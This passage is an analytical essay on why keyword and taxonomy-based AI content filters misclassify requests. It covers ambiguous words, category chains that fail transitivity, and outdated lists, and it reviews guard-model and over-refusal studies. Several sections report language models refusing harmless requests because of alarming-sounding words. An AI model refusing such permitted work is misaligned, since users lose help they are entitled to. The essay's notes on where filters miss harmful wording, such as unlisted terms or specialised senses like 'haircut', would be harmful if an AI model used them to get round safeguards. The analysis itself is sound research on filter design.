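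The guard models each labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these sentences unsafe, or about 1.5% to 4.2%. Intellectual property and privacy accounted for 68.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe labels, and "Indiscriminate Weapons" for 6.7%, which is at least 260 sentences. None of this is hyponym evasion, because the four filters look for slurs, sexual content and toxicity, and have no category for weapons.

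Toxic language is different, since three of the four filters are meant to catch it. The guard model MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences under "Representation & Toxicity" that had passed every filter. Some of these may be subtypes of abuse that the filters don't connect with the category, but we can't tell from the counts alone. Two reviewers of a 500-sentence sample would have kept 91.3% of the content that guard models flagged, so many of the verdicts may be false alarms. The researchers chose the sample to include many disagreements between systems, so this percentage would probably not hold for all flagged sentences.

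The slur list more clearly misses a subtype. It focuses on racist and misogynist terms, and it flagged 3.5% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 5.7% for cisgender people. The sexual word list and all three guard models flagged the transgender sentences more often. Stranisci and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the slur list has no vocabulary related to transgender people.

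Guard models may also depend on particular words more than their written categories suggest. Two of the three agreed moderately with the sexual word list, with a kappa of about 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models may be reacting to the same words, or sentences with those words may often violate the models' own policies.

### Keeping a list up to date

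A list contains the subtypes that someone knew about when they wrote it. As manufacturers introduce new products, scientists name new substances and users invent slang, the category grows but the list stays the same. If new names came to make up 10% of forbidden requests and the list caught none of them, a recall of 98% would fall to about 88%.

Dictionaries change too. HyperDic lists 19 direct hyponyms of "weapon", while the 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet has 20. Princeton no longer develops the original WordNet, so an operator who used it to expand a category would have to find newer terms elsewhere. The National Library of Medicine revises MeSH every year, which is part of the work of keeping automatic expansion reliable.

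A definition by purpose doesn't need a new entry for each new subtype. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses both lists and a definition by purpose. Its three schedules list particular chemicals and families of chemicals, and states must declare certain activities involving them and admit inspectors. The ban itself is broader. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

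Chlorine shows why the treaty needs the criterion. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water and none of the schedules list it, but a shell filled with chlorine to poison soldiers is a chemical weapon. The schedules can also lag behind new weapons. The treaty's members added Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, after an attack in England the year before. The criterion doesn't depend on the schedules, so it had already prohibited using these agents to poison people.

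*Deep Ignorance* uses a list to decide which documents its classifier checks. A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the training data without being checked. By contrast, a chemical missing from the treaty's schedules avoids some routine declarations and inspections but is still subject to the ban. A filter built like the treaty would use its list for quick decisions and still check unlisted requests against the definition. This would take more computation, because the filter would have to apply the definition to almost everything.

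Dictionary definitions of "weapon" also refer to purpose or use, but they differ on which uses count. WordNet's includes hunting, while MeSH's mentions only combat or fighting to kill or incapacitate. A whaling gun, which HyperDic lists as a subtype of "gun", is therefore a weapon under WordNet's definition but not clearly one under MeSH's. An operator who defines a filter by purpose instead of by a list still has to decide which purposes to forbid.

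Someone then has to judge each case. A tonne of chlorine is normal at a waterworks but suspicious at an address with no use for it. Inspectors can visit the site, examine records and compare the quantity with the stated need. A filter usually has only the conversation. Two people can ask the same question about storing chlorine for different reasons, and a filter that receives only the question must treat them alike. They could be asked for their reasons, but either could lie.

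Human judges don't always agree about the same text. The two reviewers in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues weighed the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it. They made the same decision for 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46.

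## Words with more than one sense

A word list that contains "bow" blocks questions about archery, but also questions about violins, gift ribbons and the front of a ship. "Bow" names a kind of weapon in only one of its senses. Premise 2 of the argument for coverage must therefore specify that h, in the sense the user means, is a hyponym of H, in the sense used in the policy. The University of Cambridge's *Natural Language Processing* course includes this qualification in its basic example: "(a sense of) dog is a hyponym of (a sense of) animal".

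Synonyms can also have more than one sense. "Arms" and "weapons" mean nearly the same thing in phrases like "arms dealer", but "arms" can also mean the body part. An operator who adds "arms" to the list as a synonym for "weapons" therefore also blocks first-aid questions about broken arms. Expanding the category with WordNet doesn't prevent this, because the last step copies names into a list without their senses.

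### Concepts and words

Murphy (2009), in *Hyponymy, meronymy, and other relations*, writes that inclusion relations such as hyponymy are "rarely relations among words and almost always relations among concepts or things". Muskets, for example, would be a kind of weapon even if English had no word for them.

Murphy accepts that synonymy and antonymy involve words. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but many people would hesitate to call "hot" and "chilly" opposites, even though the temperatures contrast. Hyponymy is less sensitive to the choice of word. A musket is still a weapon if someone calls it by its French name, "mousquet". If Murphy is right, a filter has to identify the concept behind a request before hyponymy can affect the verdict. A filter that only matches a list of English names doesn't identify the concept, so it can miss a request about a "mousquet" and block one about a violin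 bow.

### Words that name a category and its subtype

Sometimes one sense of a word is a hyponym of another, which linguists call autohyponymy. "Drink", for example, can mean to consume any liquid or only alcohol. A rule against discussing drinks covers lemonade if the rule-maker meant the broad sense, but not if they meant alcohol.

Koskela (2014), in *Inclusion, Contrast and Polysemy in Dictionaries*, examines pairs of words in which the broader one can either include the other or contrast with it. Someone in boots who is asked "Are you wearing shoes?" can truthfully answer yes, if "shoes" means footwear in general, or no, if it excludes boots. "Finger" and "thumb", "cup" and "mug", "animal" and "bird", and "plant" and "tree" work the same way. Koskela argues that the broader words have two readings rather than one vague one, because "A mug is a cup but it is not a cup" can be true if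 the first "cup" is read broadly and the second narrowly.

Dictionaries are an unreliable guide to these readings. Koskela looked up 12 such words in seven dictionaries, and only 30 of the 84 entries listed both readings separately. All seven defined "shoe" only in the broad sense. Yet in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts and speech, "shoe" excluded boots in 94 of the 105 relevant passages where the two words appeared close together. Across the 12 pairs, the narrow reading accounted for an average of 82.4% of such passages, from 56.1% for "duck" (versus "drake") to 98.9% for "cow" (versus "bull"). More than half of the passages joined the two words with "and", which Koskela considers weak evidence of a contrast. The percentages also don't apply to texts that mention "shoe" without "boot".

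Policies often mention both a category and its subtype. A "no animals" sign covers parrots, but if a policy has separate headings for "Animals" and "Birds", a reader will probably not look for parrots under "Animals". An operator who adds a "Birds" heading to give birds special treatment may therefore narrow what readers take "Animals" to cover, without changing its wording. Writing "animals, including birds" avoids the problem.

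The operator can't rely on a general rule to predict which words will shift this way. "Book" excluded dictionaries in only 5 of the 68 passages that Koskela checked for comparison. The shift also varies between languages. Koskela cites the linguist Thomas Becker's observation that German "Finger" doesn't have the sense that excludes thumbs. Even an accurate translation of a policy could therefore change what it covers.

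### One ambiguous word, two kinds of error

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 requests that contain the word "bow", of which 100 are about archery and 900 are about music, ribbons or ships. The policy forbids weapons. If the verdict depends only on the word, the filter treats all 1,000 alike. Blocking them catches every archery request but also blocks 900 harmless ones, for a precision of 10%. Allowing them misses all 100 archery requests. Changing the threshold only switches between these two outcomes. To tell the senses apart, the filter has to use other words in the request.

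A filter could instead assume that each word has its most common sense. This might work fairly well for "bow", but for other words it causes the filter to block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

| Word | Everyday sense | Specialised sense | Error if the filter assumes the everyday sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill | end a life | stop a running program | may block a harmless programming question |
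| haircut | have one's hair cut | count an asset at less than its market value | may miss a request to deceive lenders |

The same shortcut makes a filter refuse harmless requests containing "kill" and miss a harmful one containing "haircut". A developer who tests only alarming words like "kill" will not find out whether the filter misses harmful uses of ordinary words.

### Harmless senses of alarming words

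*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of over-refusal. It contains 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe questions as contrasts. Each unsafe question differs from a safe one by a small edit, such as replacing "a Python process" with "a person" after "kill". One of the ten types uses homonyms, words with both a safe and an unsafe meaning, as in buying a can of coke or executing a plan.

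The models tested are now about three years old. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 7 of the 25 homonym questions and partly refused another 6. Without that prompt, it fully refused 2 and partly refused 2. GPT-4 answered all 25, and so did a small model from Mistral when it had no safety instructions. The Mistral model's good result reflects a low refusal rate overall, since it fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe questions, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4.

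Röttger and colleagues suggest that the failures come from "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models respond to particular words rather than the whole question. A model might learn to refuse at the word "killing" if it appeared mostly in unsafe examples during safety training. They could not check this because the developers had not published the training data. Confusion between senses can't explain all of the refusals. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully or partly refused every question in which a context such as a video game made an unsafe-sounding act harmless, even though it mostly recognised the context.

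A good score on 25 questions is weak evidence that a model avoids this error. If the questions were a random sample, a model that refused 11% of all such questions would have about a 5% chance of refusing none of the 25. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing their test doesn't show a general strength.

The problem persists in later models. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process speech, still uses the Python process example to explain over-refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an unrelated word to the end of each of 20 harmless requests that a model with 4 billion parameters almost never refused. Ten words that their method had identified as especially likely to cause refusals raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

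Zhang and colleagues also added unrelated words to 130 harmful requests that eight open models had all answered. Refusals rose by between 10 and 49 points, depending on the model. The models arguably should have refused these requests, but not because of an unrelated word. When the researchers asked the 4-billion-parameter model in a separate chat which word didn't belong, it could reliably identify the word in 267 of 321 requests with a word added at the end. It still refused those requests more often than the originals. A model that can identify an irrelevant word may therefore still fail to ignore it when deciding whether to refuse.

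### How harmless wording becomes a reason to refuse

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the cause in safety training. Developers commonly train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. One request might ask for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. The deception is harmful, but other parts of the request, such as "can you help me" and making a video, are harmless. The example doesn't show which part justified the refusal, so the model may come to associate every part with refusing.

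To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep everything else. A request to steal documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. Xue and colleagues call the harmless remainder a "refusal trigger". They then trained a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to refuse very little. Their training objective was

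L = α × L_harmful + (1 − α) × L_benign

where L_harmful measures how far the model is from refusing the harmful requests, L_benign measures how far it is from answering ordinary ones, and α sets the balance between the two.

Before training, the model refused 3.63% of the triggers. After training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), it refused 100%. With α = 0.2, which gives most of the weight to benign examples, it still refused 71.37%. The researchers then rewrote the triggers to be less and less like the originals. At α = 0.2, the model refused 45.38% of the least similar versions. This drop fits the researchers' account, but the rate is still far above the 2.01% before training.

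To fix this, they turn the triggers into benign training examples with helpful answers. The model then sees similar wording in both refused and answered requests, so only the harmful part distinguishes them. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers. The table gives results for the modified Llama 3.

| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca examples | With trigger-based examples |
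|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless general requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmless database questions refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8k) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Hard over-refusal questions refused (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The 248 examples prevented far more over-refusal than a set almost 90 times as large. When the researchers built the benign examples from less similar rewrites, refusals of the Koala requests rose to between 54% and 61%, about the same as with Alpaca. Similarity to the harmful training data therefore seems to matter more than quantity. But with the 248 examples, the model also failed to refuse almost six times as many SORRY-Bench requests. Xue and colleagues also write that their method reduced refusals below the level before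 safety training, but their figures for this model are above that level on every harmless test.

The paper attributes the large improvement on database questions partly to ambiguous words. "Drop", "inject" and "execute" sound dangerous in some contexts but are ordinary terms in SQL, a language for working with databases. Ambiguity may be part of the explanation, but refusals of school maths problems, which don't depend on SQL terms, fell slightly further. A model that refuses 95.75% of maths problems has learned to refuse nearly everything, so confusing the senses of a few words can't be its main fault.

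The models in this study are small and old. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and such searches can also confuse the senses of a word. A similar method tried by Röttger and colleagues counted GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster.

### Harmful senses of ordinary words

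In finance, a haircut is the amount a lender subtracts from an asset's value when accepting it as security for a loan, in case its price falls. With a 20% haircut, a $100 bond counts as $80 of security. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a request for ways to hide large haircuts as an example of harm that a general guard model might miss. Haircuts are legitimate, but hiding a large one from a lender is a subtype of financial deception. A filter that interprets "haircut" in its everyday sense has no basis for classifying the request that way.

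Choi and colleagues trained a guard model called ExpGuard to recognise such requests. They collected terms from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories, removed the names of people, organisations and places, and used GPT-4o and human reviewers to select terms that could appear in harmful requests. This left 2,646 terms: 989 from finance, 1,012 from healthcare and 645 from law. GPT-4o then wrote harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three other language models assigned each prompt to one of 13 categories of harm or labelled it harmless, and the researchers kept the prompt only if at least two of them agreed.

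The test set has 2,275 items, of which 964 are financial, 771 medical and 540 legal. Experts checked only the financial items, although Choi and colleagues describe the test set as annotated by experts. These experts were co-authors who worked at a bank, and they saw the language models' label before giving their own. The medical and legal labels come from the language models alone.

The main comparison is with WildGuard, an open guard model from 2024. The scores are F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. "Prompts" means judging users' requests, and "responses" means judging a chatbot's answers.

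| Field | WildGuard, prompts | ExpGuard, prompts | WildGuard, responses | ExpGuard, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 84.8 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 96.7 |
| Medicine | 81.0 | 91.2 | 62.8 | 86.2 |
| Law | 88.0 | 94.6 | 83.1 | 92.4 |
| All | 84.4 | 93.3 | 77.4 | 92.7 |

Choi and colleagues report that ExpGuard improves on WildGuard by "up to" 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses, but these are percentage-point differences in the overall scores. The gains in medicine are larger, at 10.2 and 23.4 points. A version of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard did better than WildGuard on responses, however, scoring 87.2 overall, 5.5 points behind ExpGuard.

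Training on specialised terms seems to explain the gain on prompts but not the gain on responses. Without the financial, medical and legal training data, the score for prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's. The score for responses fell only from 92.7 to 92.0.

The prompt result may also overstate how well ExpGuard would handle unfamiliar terms. The training and test prompts came from the same pool, for which GPT-4o wrote about ten prompts per term. Unless the researchers kept all the prompts about a term on the same side of the split, ExpGuard could have been trained on other prompts about haircuts. A term held out of training would be a better test of coverage.

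### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

Some of the labels are open to dispute. For example, the dataset labels as harmful a question about arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome of an event with different bookmakers at odds that guarantee a profit. If one bookmaker pays $210 for a winning $100 bet on one player in a tennis match, and another pays the same on the opponent, betting $100 with each costs $200 and returns $210 whoever wins. According to the explanation for the label, the practice "isn't always illegal", but many platforms forbid it. A guard model that allows the question may interpret the term correctly but apply a different standard.

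The labelling models also disagreed with each other and with themselves. One prompt concerned latency arbitrage, which means profiting from small delays between prices in different markets. Two of the three models labelled the prompt as fraud, and the third, which misdescribed what the prompt asked for, labelled it harmless. All three reversed their verdicts when they judged an answer that explained the practice. Another prompt asked about performing Durkan's test, in which a doctor presses on a patient's wrist to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two models put the question in the forbidden category "Unqualified Professional Advice" and one labelled it harmless, although all three recognised the test as a medical procedure.

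The standard also varies between fields. The bank employees marked a prompt unsafe only if it clearly asked for something illegal or for a way around the law. In healthcare, by contrast, 1,094 of the dataset's 4,022 harmful items fall under "Unqualified Professional Advice", a category that can include legal questions. A guard model whose policy allows general medical information would lose points for following it.

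ExpGuard's advantage over WildGuard is greatest in healthcare, which is also where the labels were least certain. All three labelling models chose the same category for 75.6% of the generated finance prompts and 68.7% of the legal ones, but for only 50.5% of the healthcare ones, though some of these disagreements were about the type of harm, not whether there was any.

A fairly small number of disputed labels could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a test has 100 prompts labelled harmful and 100 labelled harmless, and a guard model's classifications match the labels on all but 15 of the harmful prompts, which its own policy allows. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 85%, so its F1 score is 91.9, about 8 points below perfect, even though it interpreted every term correctly. A model trained on labels from the same process would learn to reproduce the disputed labels and avoid most of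 that loss. ExpGuard's 8.9-point lead on prompts could therefore reflect better recognition of specialised terms, closer agreement with the labellers, or both.

Some evidence suggests that recognising the terms matters. Hiding haircuts from lenders is deceptive under almost any policy, and the bank employees' verdicts on financial prompts agreed closely with the models' labels (a kappa of 0.89), although the employees saw those labels first, which may have influenced them. A tester could separate the two explanations by writing each harmful request twice, once with the specialised term and once with its meaning in plain language. If a guard model blocks only the plain version, it has probably failed to recognise the term. If it allows both, the cause is more likely its policy or its handling of that kind of harm.

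## Where "is a kind of" stops carrying over

A program that expands "weapon" with a dictionary adds "pistol" to the list indirectly, by finding that a pistol is a kind of firearm, a firearm is a kind of gun and a gun is a kind of weapon. This works only if "is a kind of" is transitive, meaning that whenever A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, A is also a kind of C.

Set inclusion is always transitive. If A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C, then A ⊆ C, because every A is a B and every B is a C. Hyponymy defined over properties works the same way. If X(x) → Y(x) and Y(x) → Z(x) hold for every possible x, so does X(x) → Z(x).

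Many people agree that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. Set inclusion is always transitive, so either one of the first two statements does not describe inclusion or a word changed its meaning between them.

### Car seats, chairs and furniture

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested such chains on 20 students. The broad category was furniture, and the five narrower categories were chairs, beds, lamps, shelves and cases, each with 16 objects. The students rated on a seven-point scale whether each object belonged to its narrower category, whether it was furniture, and whether chairs, beds and so on were furniture.

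Hampton counted only the ratings of students who agreed that the narrower category was furniture. In 287 of these 1,279 cases (22.4%), the student accepted the object as, say, a chair but rejected it as furniture. In a second experiment with 22 students, eight broad categories and 121 objects, this happened in 509 of 2,401 cases (21.2%). The table shows some of the objects.

| Object or activity | Accepted as | Rejected as | Students |
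|---|---|---|---|
| Car seat | chair | furniture | 10 of 20 |
| Car headlight | lamp | furniture | 15 of 18 |
| Big Ben | clock | furniture | 14 of 15 |
| Husky in a sled team | dog | pet | 12 of 22 |
| Flick-knife | knife | kitchen utensil | 22 of 22 |
| Rifle bayonet | knife | kitchen utensil | 16 of 22 |
| Catching herring in a trawler | fishing | sport | 21 of 21 |

Because Hampton picked the objects to produce failures, and expected about a quarter of them to do so, these percentages do not measure how often chains fail in general. The failures were not random slips, though, since the students tended to fail on the same objects for most of the narrower categories. In the second experiment, the students rated the links between the narrower and broader categories again after seeing all the counterexamples, and their ratings gave no sign that they had changed their minds. They still held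 that dogs are pets, even if they had just said that a sled husky is a dog and not a pet.

### Why the chains break

One explanation is that the middle word changes meaning. "Lamp" might mean a household lamp in "a lamp is furniture" and any light source in "a headlight is a lamp". Hampton found a way to test this. If the middle word is ambiguous, students who stick to one meaning should say that a headlight is neither a lamp nor furniture.

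The dog ratings show how the test works. Eleven of the 22 students said that a wolf is a dog but not a pet, and the other 11 said that it is neither. This fits an ambiguity in "dog", which can mean the domestic animal or any member of the dog family. But all 22 said that a husky is a dog, and ten of them said that it is also a pet. An ambiguity in "dog" therefore can't explain why the other 12 broke the chain for the husky.

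Hampton applied this test to the 44 objects for which between a quarter and three quarters of responses accepted the object in the narrower category but rejected it from the broader one. Among the other responses, 232 accepted the object in both categories and 230 rejected it from both. For most objects, one of these two types was much more common than the other. Hampton concluded that ambiguity and metaphor could explain the responses for no more than half of these objects.

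Hampton's preferred explanation is that people judge membership by resemblance to typical cases. Suppose that something belongs to a category if it has at least half of the category's typical features, and that the typical features are these:

- Furniture has legs and is found in homes.
- A chair has legs, is found in homes, has a back and is for sitting on.

A chair has both features of furniture, so it counts as furniture. A car seat has two of the four features of a chair, a back and being for sitting on, so it counts as a chair. But it has neither feature of furniture, so it doesn't count as furniture, even though chairs do. This happens because the features that car seats share with chairs are not the ones that chairs share with furniture.

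On this account, "a chair is a kind of furniture" means that chairs are typically furniture, so a few exceptions don't make it false. Hampton expected that most of the students would have said no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. "Typically" is not transitive. Even if 90% of As are Bs and 90% of Bs are Cs, no A has to be a C, because the As that are Bs may all be among the 10% of Bs that aren't Cs.

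Hampton also considered giving each link a strength and multiplying the strengths along the chain. With two links of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, each link passes but the chain does not, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. One problem is that this model predicts an object always becomes less typical as the category gets broader, and Hampton knew of no evidence for that.

Croft and Cruse (2004), in *A dynamic construal approach to sense relations Ⅰ*, propose that hyponymy holds between "particular contextual construals of words" and not between the words themselves. A construal is the interpretation someone gives a word on a particular occasion. Someone considering whether dogs are pets may think of dogs in people's homes, but interpret "pet" more strictly when the question is about a sled team. Inclusion is still transitive as long as every word keeps the same construal, but people don't keep construals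 constant from one question to the next.

Hampton's test can't rule this out, because it checks only for changes in the middle word. The students may have used "dog" consistently but shifted their interpretation of "pet". The resemblance account has difficulties too. In *Hyponymy and Its Varieties*, Cruse (2002) pays particular attention to the problems of characterising hyponymy by prototypes, the typical cases around which categories form.

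The dictionary chain runs from pepper spray through chemical weapons to weapons of mass destruction. Each link looks reasonable to someone thinking of typical chemical weapons such as nerve gas, but few operators who ban weapons of mass destruction have pepper spray in mind. Whichever account is right, an operator can catch such mistakes by comparing every item on the expanded list directly with the category named in the policy. The 48 senses counted earlier below "weapon" would require 48 checks.

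### Kinds and roles

Other links break because "weapon" can name either a kind of object or a temporary role. A sword is a weapon by design, even in a display case, but a kitchen knife is one only while someone uses it, or means to use it, to hurt somebody.

Whether something is a sword depends only on the object, so we can write Sword(x). Whether it plays the role of a weapon also depends on a person and a time, so we can write Weapon(x, p, t), meaning that person p uses x, or intends to use it, to injure someone at time t. Neither "kitchen knife" nor "sword" is a hyponym of "weapon" in this sense, because most kitchen knives are never used or intended to injure anyone, and a sword can sit in a display case without anyone intending to injure someone with it. Premise 2, that the subtype is a hyponym of the forbidden category, is true for swords only if the policy uses "weapon" for a kind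 of object rather than a role. WordNet's definition of a weapon as an instrument "used in fighting or hunting" fits either reading, because "used" could describe what the instrument is for or what someone is doing with it.

"Weapon" can name a role, and a role has no fixed list of subtypes. People have hit each other with walking sticks, bottles, chairs and frying pans, and almost any heavy or sharp object could be used as a weapon without changing in any way. A filter that covers every kind of object ever used as a weapon will block questions about most of the things in a house, but limiting the list to objects designed as weapons will let through requests to hurt someone with anything else.

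Suppose 10,000 questions mention kitchen knives and five of them are about hurting someone. A filter that checks only for the name must either block 9,995 harmless questions or miss all five harmful ones. A better definition of "kitchen knife" wouldn't help, because all the questions are about the same kind of object. They differ in what the person wants to do, so the filter has to infer intent, usually from the conversation alone.

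Several of Hampton's chains end in a role. A dog is a pet if someone keeps it as a pet, and fishing is a sport if people do it for sport rather than for a living. The chain ending with knives as kitchen utensils had a 44% failure rate, the highest in the second experiment. But "tool", like "kitchen utensil", describes what an object is for, and chains ending in "tool" failed only 2% to 11% of the time, because the students accepted almost anything as a tool. The experiment was not designed to compare kinds with roles, so these figures are only suggestive.

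Psychologists also study categories people make up for a purpose, such as things to pack for a camping trip. Rodriguez and colleagues left these "ad hoc" categories out of their tests of language models and noted that they may have no taxonomic structure. Experiments on models have mostly used everyday kinds such as birds, shoes and toys, so they provide little evidence about how a model would treat a role.

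### How far people extend a property

Rodriguez and colleagues took the design of their "daxable" test from psychology, where experimenters tell people that a category has some property and ask whether a subtype has it too.

The answers depend on typicality, or how good an example of the category something is. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat robins as the best example of a bird and penguins as one of the worst, with ravens and parrots in between, according to the review in Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*. In 1998, Steven Sloman showed that people were more likely to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, Sloman concluded that people might be judging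 how similar the two categories are instead of consulting a stored taxonomy.

Part of this effect may be reasonable. Hampton (2012), in *Thinking Intuitively*, distinguishes generalities such as "Ducks lay eggs" from quantified statements such as "All U.S. presidents are male". "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though drakes don't lay any. If someone hears that birds have a certain hormone and takes this as a generality, it makes sense for them to be less sure that penguins have it.

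That excuse does not apply when the statement is about all members of the category. Anyone who believes something of all sofas should also believe it of all uncomfortable handmade sofas. Yet in a series of experiments reported in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006), people often accepted the general statement and rejected the specific one. When they accepted both, they tended to be more confident in the general one.

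If all sofas have backs, then all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backs. The second claim is therefore at least as probable as the first, and someone who is 90% sure of the first should be at least 90% sure of the second. But uncomfortable handmade sofas are less typical than sofas in general, so a person who judges by resemblance wrongly becomes less confident as the description gets more specific.

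Psychologists disagree about the cause. In the better-known conjunction fallacy, people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Some researchers explain this with Bayesian confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Jönsson and Assarsson (2016), in *A problem for confirmation theoretic accounts of the conjunction fallacy*, argue that such explanations can't account for the inverse version.

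These experiments tested beliefs about properties, not prohibitions. People may apply "no weapons" more strictly than "birds have this hormone", because whoever makes a rule can declare that it has no exceptions. But people label the examples that train many filters. If they apply bans to subtypes the way they apply properties, they would label questions about an ordinary sword more consistently than questions about a blunt ceremonial one, even if the policy covers both.

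### Whether language models follow the chain

Researchers have tested transitivity in language models mainly by examining the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, took chains of three noun senses from WordNet, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact. They ran WordNet's example sentences for each sense through BERT, a small language model from 2018, and recorded the vectors. A simple classifier then gave each pair of senses the label of the most similar pair in its training data.

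On 666 test chains, the classifier was right about 63.1% of the lower links, 66.3% of the upper links and 66.2% of the implied links from bottom to top. When it got both links of a chain right, it got the implied link right 82.4% of the time. This is roughly halfway between the 66% expected if its answer about the implied link were unrelated to the other two and the 100% expected if it were perfectly consistent.

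Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, point out that the training data for such classifiers included implied links as well as direct ones. A classifier can therefore learn that robins are animals from examples, so its success doesn't show that transitivity is built into the model's representations.

Cao and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on direct links only. For each relation r, the classifier learns a table of weights W_r and computes the score

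z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

where e_w and e_v are the vectors for the two words. It predicts the relation with the highest score. The researchers tested it on pairs between two and nine steps apart in WordNet, using nouns that it had not seen in training. They measured success with F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the F1 of a classifier trained on random vectors. A result of 0 therefore means that the model's vectors were no more useful than random numbers.

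| Model | Direct links to a hypernym | Implied links to a hypernym (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ModernBERT (395 million) | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA (8 billion) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| fastText (an older method that ignores context) | 0.12 | −0.06 |

The scores fell with distance. Llama's scores stayed above 0.10 for pairs two to six steps apart and dropped below zero at nine steps. The partial tree described earlier has five levels, so nothing in it is nine steps below "weapon", and the middle of this range is more relevant to filters.

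These scores are low even for direct links, so they are limited evidence about transitivity. A classifier that rarely detects that a robin is a bird is unlikely to detect that it is an animal. A model might also answer "Is a robin an animal?" correctly using information that this classifier can't extract.

A hierarchy can be much easier to find under cleaner conditions. Sobotka and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on facts about eight invented items, which belonged to a three-level hierarchy that the text never stated. A standard clustering method recovered the hierarchy from the model's vectors without error. Cao and colleagues worked with more than 10,000 senses of real nouns in ordinary sentences, where words have several meanings and some are much rarer than others. This harder test is closer to the conditions a filter works under, because policies also contain real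 nouns.

Hyponymy also has a direction, and models don't represent the two directions equally. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) swapped the two words in each pair and checked whether a classifier reversed its answer. For pairs labelled as hypernymy, accuracy fell by only 0.07 to 0.09. Overall, the models favoured hypernymy over hyponymy, which suggests that going from the specific to the general is easier for them. This may help a filter that has to connect "halberd" with "weapon", but an operator who asks a model to list all the subtypes of "weapon" may get less reliable results.

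Asking the model directly is simpler. In *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023) started with 100 everyday things, such as shoes and dogs, and took their direct hypernyms and hyponyms from WordNet. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sandal is a type of shoe. They gave the older models BERT and T5 phrases to complete, such as "a sandal is a type of", and counted an answer as right if the correct word was among the model's 50 most likely completions.

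The four models recognised 30% to 83% of the links from everyday things up to their hypernyms, while people recognised 88%. For the links from hyponyms up to the everyday things, the models recognised 43% to 60% and people 96%. When a model got both links of a chain right, the researchers also asked it about the implied link from the hyponym to the hypernym. None of the models was fully consistent, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-4.

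The correct answer to each of these questions was yes, so a model that always answered yes would have got a perfect score. Shani and colleagues checked for this by asking the GPT models 200 questions about unrelated things, such as whether a dishwasher is a type of tent, and neither model answered yes to any of them. This rules out blind agreement, but the models may still tend to answer yes whenever two things are related in any way.

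### Whether properties carry over

In 2022, models could often apply a category's property to a new member if the text contained no distracting information. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models with made-up words. A model might be given "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" and the same text with "penguin" in place of "robin". It passed if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "robin". The models passed 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

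The researchers then added a second made-up animal as a distraction. Given that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, the model had to attribute the ability to fly to the wug. Average accuracy fell to 59.2% when the sentence about the dax came first, and to 47.2%, about the same as guessing, when it came just before the conclusion. The largest of the 22 models, with 6 billion parameters, scored as much as 26.2 points below chance. It tended to attribute the property to whichever animal came last in the text. On a smaller set of items, the much larger GPT-3 also scored below chance when the distracting sentence came just before the conclusion.

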